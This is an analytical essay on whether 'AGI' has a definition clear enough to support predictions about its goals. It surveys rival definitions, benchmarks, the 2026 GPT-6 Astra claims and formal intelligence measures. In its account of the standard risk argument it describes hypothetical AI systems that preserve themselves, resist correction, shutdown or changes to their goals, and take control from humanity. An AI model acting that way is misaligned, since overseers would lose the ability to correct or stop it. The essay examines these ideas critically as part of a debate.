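# Is "AGI" defined well enough to support confident claims about its goals and behaviour?

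## The objection and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. People disagree about the exact meaning and about whether AGI already exists. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build it. A large literature on the dangers of advanced AI predicts that AGI would have goals of its own, that those goals would probably clash with human ones, and that it would resist attempts to correct it or switch it off. A common objection is that the term has no settled definition, so nobody can say with confidence what AGI would want or do.

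### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "AGI" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud considered what would happen to the military balance if machines could take over the work of human minds. He used the term for systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can stand in for a person in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs as different as running a mine and planning a battle.

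The name spread separately from Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed a less controversial title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years afterwards. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence* in November 2006.

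Its opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", programs that perform one kind of task, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and cannot apply their ability elsewhere. The contrast was partly a protest against the direction of AI research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that the term caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks. They pointed to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, took the term as a slight on everybody else's research.

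A word coined to mark a contrast can be useful without an exact boundary. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner (2026) compares AGI to a cloud, which people can point out to each other from far away. For about two decades, AI was so far from meeting any definition of AGI that this kind of pointing was enough. She thinks the best systems are now inside the cloud, because they meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

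The idea of a machine that surpasses human ability is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The usual term today is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied in *Superintelligence* (2014) to any intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". By these definitions, superintelligence is well above AGI, which is roughly human-level, but many discussions of risk move from one to the other without noting the change.

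### The usual argument for danger

The argument has no official version. Katja Grace assembled one from conversations and reading in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), then listed the holes she saw in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) With two of Bostrom's theses added, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. People will build AI systems more capable than the most capable human.
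2. Such systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they will act so as to bring about particular outcomes.
3. Their final goals will probably differ from what people want.
4. Almost any final goal will give them reasons to gain resources, stay in operation and prevent interference.
5. Because they are more capable than people, they will get their way, and humanity will lose control of its future.

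A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues as a step towards something else. John Danaher's *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) says that Bostrom's book never seems to define "final goal", but that the idea is straightforward: a final goal is the one that everything else the agent does is meant to serve.

The claim that the systems' goals will differ from human ones relies on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states it as the claim that an agent of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. One of his examples is a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that a clever enough machine would see that its goal was foolish or cruel and drop it. But the thesis is only about which goals are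 possible, so the argument needs further premises to show that goals different from ours are likely. In Grace's outline, these are that nobody knows how to specify human goals or how to give a system a chosen goal reliably, and that machine learning tends to produce systems with goals other than the ones their developers trained them for.

The fourth step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, because some means are useful for nearly any goal. For example, an agent that wants something in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goals, since a later self with different goals would not pursue the present ones. Bostrom allows exceptions,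 such as an agent that might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it. But he thinks the pattern is strong enough that people may be able to predict some of what a superintelligence does while knowing "virtually nothing" about its final goals. This is an ambitious claim about a machine that nobody has built, so it is easy to see why it attracts an objection about definitions.

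Writers who accept the outline differ widely in how sure they are of the conclusion. Grace calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" and does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), they write that powerful AIs "will probably have their own goals that they stubbornly pursue", arguing that stubborn pursuit of goals is useful for a wide range of tasks. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people and turn the world's resources to their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

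### The objection in premise form

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) write in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI "famously lacks a precise meaning" and does not refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive. They advise anyone who hears about "the promise or threat of AGI" to ask what social or political problem the speaker wants to hide. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025) goes further in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, calling AGI "undefinable". According to Scientific American's article, claims about AGI's risks and benefits are hard to interpret without a consensus on what the term means.

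Stated as an argument, the objection has two premises and a conclusion.

1. AGI has no agreed definition.
2. Confident claims about a thing's goals and behaviour need a definition that fixes the relevant properties.
3. So confident claims about AGI's goals and behaviour are unsupported.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, even among people who are alarmed about AGI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against the race to build it, concedes in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* that it was never "a particularly well-defined term". The computer scientist Pei Wang writes in Temple University's overview *Artificial General Intelligence* that there was no consensus on the definition at the beginning either, among the contributors to the 2006 book or the roughly 40 researchers at a workshop that year. Goertzel, who popularised the term, criticises it himself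 on the grounds that no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has "a totally clear idea" of what intelligence means.

Comparing the two founding texts shows why the second premise is appealing. Pennachin and Goertzel describe AGI as software that "controls itself autonomously, with its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Under that description, the prediction that AGI will have a will of its own is almost true by definition. Gubrud's definition includes none of these traits, and he expected that leaders could send a fully automated war machine into action "without delay or resistance", meaning that it would obey. The same prediction about AGI's goals is therefore nearly trivial under Pennachin and Goertzel's description and unsupported under Gubrud's.

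The same disagreement continues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, where a contributor to the philosophy site Daily Nous questions other authors' claim that intelligence does not require autonomy. Those authors draw a comparison with the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers but only when asked. The contributor would want much more argument before accepting the claim. If those authors are right, a system could count as generally intelligent and have no goals beyond answering the question it was asked.

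Still, the conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. The first premise is that AGI has no *agreed* definition, but under the second, whoever makes the claim only needs to *have* one. A writer can meet that requirement by defining the term and reasoning from the definition, even if others in the field use the word differently. Bostrom partly does this by defining intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" and deriving his theses for agents that have it. As it stands, the objection applies to claims that rest on the bare word "AGI" but may not apply to claims that rest on something more specific.

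A definition may not always be necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares usually avoid the term AGI because it could reasonably mean several things, and they say their claims do not depend on a theory of how intelligence works. They argue that a person can see a truck coming without knowing how its engine works. This comparison is fair to the extent that their argument relies on properties visible from outside. Grace lists other vague terms in the case that AI is dangerous, including "control", "power" and "alignment with human values", although she guesses that closer study would clarify them without weakening that case.

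### Three different complaints

People raise the objection for different reasons, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

Some critics object that people use "AGI" to mean different things without realising it. Toner imagines three people who think they are discussing the same thing. One means o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with access to tools. Another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, consciousness included. This did little harm while it seemed that AI might meet all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities have turned out to be uneven, so it may meet some definitions years before others. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists an "Illusion of Consensus" first among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse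 for researchers choosing goals. The problem is serious, but forecasters can easily avoid it by naming the milestone they have in mind, as Toner advises. Examples include AI that fully automates AI research and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

Speaking plainly about "AGI" will not help if the term refers to nothing. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, for example, and for related reasons they are poor long-term planners. If she is right, talk of a system's "level" of intelligence has no obvious meaning, and success in one area is weak evidence about ability in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper,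 explicitly draws the second conclusion. It argues that an excellent IQ score does not justify assuming that an AI system has broad abilities outside the test, and that a silly mistake does not show that it lacks them. But even if no single ability can do everything, a machine could still have a great many separate abilities, and such a machine might do most of what the risk argument requires.

The remaining complaint concerns what people include in the word "intelligence". *Response to Cegłowski on Superintelligence* (2017) paraphrases the programmer Maciej Cegłowski as charging that many arguments about AI safety rely on "definition tricks". Such a trick joins two plausible statements through a term whose meaning changes between them. Suppose somebody says that a machine that beats everyone at reasoning problems is more intelligent than people, and then that anything more intelligent than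 people could talk them into anything. Each statement may sound acceptable, but "intelligent" means skill at reasoning problems in the first and something much wider in the second, and no evidence has linked the two.

Grace has related doubts about whether intelligence by itself brings power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, because of what each inherits from their society. Even within a single society, the advantage looks modest. She cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. But these comparisons are between humans, who differ from one another much less than a superintelligence would differ from all of them, and Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what humanity knows and at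 coordinating. Her examples show that the step from "more intelligent" to "more powerful" needs its own argument, but not that a superintelligence would be weak.

This complaint applies just as well to "superintelligence", so dropping the term AGI would not resolve it. Good's definition avoids it in one respect. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities, so if persuasion is one of them, the definition already implies that the machine is better at persuasion, without an extra assumption. But this definition makes an ultraintelligent machine much harder to recognise in advance, because even great skill at mathematics or programming would not show that a system was one or was about to become one.

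## What the main definitions of AGI say

Some definitions of AGI require a machine to perform as well as people on mental tasks. Others require it to do people's paid work, learn new skills as efficiently as people do, or think and act independently. A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fall well short of another.

### Performing as well as people

Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and other colleagues at Google DeepMind review nine earlier definitions and remark that Legg and Goertzel's doesn't specify which tasks or which people. To make the definition more precise, they replace its single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared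 with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is either narrow or general, and a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
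| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the minimum level it reaches across most tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may be superhuman at a few. In September 2023, the best language models could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they did worse on most other tasks, so their overall rating was Emerging.

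The grid also shows how much uses of "AGI" differ. Two researchers announced in 2023 that language models were already AGI, and their definition fits the Emerging level. Legg's fits Competent, while OpenAI's fits Exceptional. The term therefore covers performance ranging from that of an unskilled person to that of the top 1% of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues expect many of the worries about human extinction to arise at the top two levels. Predicting catastrophe from Competent AGI is a much bolder claim than predicting it from Exceptional AGI, even if both predictions just say "AGI".

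The grid is less exact than it looks because it has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues say only that the share of tasks a system must pass will probably be very high, but probably not 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

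*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a definition of AGI. It argues that the phrase has no fixed reference point because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks or a way to add up abilities. Using percentiles of skilled adults partly answers this objection by specifying the comparison group, but it still leaves the set of tasks undefined.

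### Doing people's paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is stricter than Legg's definition in two ways, because the system must beat people and must do so with little supervision.

An economic standard is attractive because people already measure economic value. But Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They also object that a system creates economic value only once somebody uses it, so a law against using it could stop it from counting as AGI. They would rather judge a system by what it can do. OpenAI's charter does not say whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues take the closure of OpenAI's robotics division in 2021 as a sign that it does not.

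For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this provision. When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", but the wording of its charter was too loose to determine when AGI had been achieved. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 to a financial test, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

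The clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that day that it would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to it would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause has ended, and The Decoder also reports that it has. Euronews (2026) noted around the same time that OpenAI's new statement of principles put less emphasis on AGI, although the charter and its definition were still on the company's website in June.

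The profit test was much more precise than the charter but a poor guide to what a system could do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars. A precise definition supports predictions about behaviour only if it is precise about something that affects behaviour.

### Learning, autonomy and an inner life

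A system may perform well because its developers prepared it for the tasks. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC series of tests, therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the system already knew, how much experience it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, applies this idea to AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system with extensive knowledge could still fall short of this standard if it learned new skills inefficiently.

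One of the oldest definitions, from Pennachin and Goertzel, describes AGI as a system that controls itself and has its own thoughts and feelings. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the related view that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Morris and colleagues leave consciousness out of their definition because scientists do not agree on how to tell whether a machine has it.

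They also leave out autonomy, which has a separate scale. At the lowest level, people do everything themselves. At higher levels, AI serves as a tool, then a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that drives the work, and at the top level it acts as a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people still choose how to use them, so a company could build an AGI and let it only answer questions. The table that sets out this scale lists misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as an example risk only at the top level.

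OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which excludes a system that only answers questions, however well it answers them. But working without supervision is different from having goals of one's own. A builder can work alone for a month and still be building the house the client ordered. The charter's definition gives some support to the risk argument's second premise, that advanced AI will be goal-directed, but leaves open whether the goals will differ from what people want.

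The table shows how the main definitions settle these choices.

| Definition | Which tasks? | Compared with whom? | Performance or learning? | Autonomy required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | Performance, with learning as one of the tasks | No |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, not further specified | Performance | Yes |
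| ARC Prize | Any skill a human can acquire | Humans, not further specified | Learning | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cognitive tasks | Well-educated adult | Performance, with tests of memory and adaptation | No |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Not one kind of task only | No stated standard | Neither in particular | Yes, with thoughts and feelings |

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues collect a sample of definitions that vary even more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asks for flexible intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability "comparable to (or beyond)" a human's. Another definition in their table requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. They also include Attard-Frost's account of intelligence as performance that depends on values and context, including who measures it. Someone who accepts that account would not expect more test results to settle which definition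 is right.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) similarly argues that three of the most cited attempts to define AGI measure different quantities: DeepMind's grid, Chollet's learning efficiency and the scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues. Averaging their results would therefore be meaningless.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) is the most detailed attempt to measure AGI numerically. Its 33 authors include Marcus, the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each.

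To work out what that involves, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory divides human thinking into broad abilities, and these into many narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from it, each worth up to 10 percentage points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
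|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
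| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people believe) 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. GPT-5 got full marks except in induction, where it got 2, and adaptation, where it got 0, for a total of 7 out of 10. The points from all ten domains add up to the overall score, and 100% means AGI. The definition specifies tasks, with examples, rather than a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available, so two graders may reach different scores.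 The project's website, run by Hendrycks and colleagues, still showed 27% and 57% in August 2026 and gave no score for any later model.

GPT-5's profile is very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness and may hide it. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories may reread a huge amount of text every time somebody uses it. They regard this as a workaround that takes a lot of computation and fails once a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

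"A Definition of AGI" gives every domain 10 points to reward breadth, but accepts that other weightings could be reasonable. It also warns that the total can mislead. A system could score 90% with zero for memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. The paper therefore recommends publishing the whole profile along with the total.

That concession matters more than it may seem, because they also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If they took the comparison literally and scored a system by its worst domain, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0%, and the scores would show no progress between them. The finer weights are also a problem for assessing risk. Planning is worth one percentage point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, so a system could score 99% without being able to plan. Yet planning is part of what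 Bostrom means by intelligence, and the usual argument that AI is dangerous depends heavily on it.

Other objections concern the use of humans as the template. Before *A Definition of AGI* came out, Morris and colleagues cautioned that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, and that researchers should check this before relying on them. The definition's treatment of workarounds is also open to dispute. A machine that keeps good searchable records of everything it has done may manage a long project well without anything like human memory. Marking it down for lacking such memory makes sense when judging whether its mind resembles ours, but less sense when judging what it could accomplish, which is what matters for risk.

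Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that earlier efforts fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It proposes a new classification of mental abilities to fill these gaps.

### Is human ability general?

All of these comparisons depend on the assumption that people are a good model of general intelligence. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, deny this in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made humans good at a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that people overlook this limit because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. He is bad at chess compared with a chess program,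 and writing a program that beats him is not especially hard.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's time and memory are limited, and that within those limits they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

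Both sides may be right, since one is talking about what brains could do in principle and the other about what they do in practice. If LeCun and his co-authors are right about the word "general", AGI is a bad name for human-level AI, but such AI could still be powerful. They say that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general. Instead of AGI, they recommend aiming for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans can't. That AI would be at least as capable as the one in the usual argument that AGI would be dangerous.

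### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a comment in Nature that human-level AI already exists. The contributor to Daily Nous questioned their comparison of AI with the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked. Goldfeder and colleagues briefly dispute the comment, saying that language alone is not enough for intelligence. They cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test", in which a machine must make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. They think the test highlights how well human intelligence adapts to new surroundings.

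The strength of this reply depends on the definition. If AGI must handle physical tasks, a language model with no body does not qualify. But Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. deliberately leave out physical skills, so under their definitions a failure to make coffee would not by itself rule a system out. The point about adapting to new situations is harder to dismiss, because both definitions include some ability to learn.

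Aguilera Briones tested one such claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under a grid of capabilities, human psychometric tests and learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definition, because there was no evidence about AI replacing workers, or under a sixth position, on which the term is unfit for yes-or-no answers. The exercise is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement, because Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and calls for others to repeat it.

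The issue came up again in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot reports that he had already declared its arrival once that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and compares the evidence about Astra with tests researchers have proposed.

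The most informative evidence is about learning. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize ran Astra in two setups. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% in the other setup, where software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. There it also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

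Astra does not clearly meet the learning definition. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra did not do. The size of the gap suggests that Astra's main difficulty was retaining its own reasoning, and that it could learn the games well enough when software retained it. The evidence on efficiency is also mixed. Astra used fewer actions than people, but its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while human players cost about $13 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is much more open-ended. It is therefore still unknown whether Astra meets the wider requirement of being able to acquire *any* skill a human can.

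On DeepMind's grid, Astra is clearly at least an Emerging AGI, since ChatGPT was one in 2023. It is harder to say whether Astra is a Competent AGI. AGI Society lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But the grid ranks systems against skilled adults, and a percentage of correct answers does not give that ranking. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He may well be right, but Competent AGI requires success at most tasks, not all. A few such failures would therefore rule Astra out only under a stricter definition, such as one that requires every human cognitive skill.

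The definition in OpenAI's own charter is harder to meet, because it requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. The AI governance expert Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that this definition exposes "serious flaws" in the claims about Astra. Benchmark scores cannot show that Astra meets it without a comparison with the people who do the work, so the claim that it does is unproven. If physical work counts, the claim is probably false, since it is hard to see how a model without a body could meet the definition.

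Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. As AGI Society explains, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The work is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it does not show that Astra could have produced the proof by itself.

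Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. An earlier list of five by Marcus included understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. High scores on mathematics or computer use do not show that Astra can do eight of the ten, so it is also unclear whether Astra passes this test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. Even a careful critic like Marcus may use more than one threshold, since he had also helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

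Pennachin and Goertzel's definition is open for a different reason: there is no accepted test for worries and feelings. ARC-AGI-3 measures "goal-setting", but there the term means working out what a game rewards. Astra's skill at finding the goal of a game is evidence that it can pursue goals it is given or discovers in a task, but not that it wants anything when there is no game to play.

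## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

Phrases such as "most cognitive tasks" and "human-level" are open to interpretation. A formula can reduce this vagueness, because every symbol needs a meaning before anyone can calculate with it. The existing formulas specify exactly how to combine their components, but somebody still has to choose the components, and different choices can produce different rankings of the same systems.

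### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal idea that they draw from experts' definitions: intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ,π)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The symbols have these meanings:

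- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one simple example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads.
- V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
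- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that IQ tests already reward people for following it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a more complicated equation fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.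 *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that adding up the results also assumes that success in different environments is comparable.

The formula gives sensible answers in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, since it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, and nobody can calculate exact scores either, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter think this is acceptable in a definition, as opposed to a practical test. They don't know how well people would score, but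 say we might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its programming language. A language with a built-in command for chess could generate a chess environment in a few bits, while a program in another language would have to include all the rules. K therefore depends on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and the formula does not specify which one to use.

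Suppose there were only two environments, A and B. Agent 1 scores 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and Agent 2 does the reverse. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for A and B are 2 and 5 bits long, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

| Reference machine | K(A) | K(B) | Agent 1's total | Agent 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 5 | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.228 | 0.1/4 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.053 |
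| Second | 5 | 2 | 0.9/32 + 0.1/4 ≈ 0.053 | 0.1/32 + 0.9/4 ≈ 0.228 |

The ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed. The same can happen with the full formula. According to Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), for any environment, there is a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on how it does there.

The usual defence is that switching universal machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, whatever the environment, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists in this field therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant, and that the theorems they prove hold for every choice.

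This is a good defence for long strings of data. If a string takes a billion bits to describe, another thousand hardly matter. But in Legg and Hutter's formula K is an exponent, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. In the example above, a difference of three bits changes each weight by a factor of eight, and the weight of A relative to B changes by a factor of 64. Real differences could be much larger, since the constant can be as long as a whole interpreter. The constant also matters most for simple environments, which have the most influence on the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. If theorists should rely only on results that hold for every machine, they can't rely on a ranking that reverses when the machine changes.

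Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent sticks to the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. With a suitable machine of this kind, doing nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, can score close to the minimum if its own reference machine differs from the one used for scoring. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

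Even a small constant can have this effect. A machine can be rigged to make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum. Leike and Hutter calculate that such a machine needs only ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

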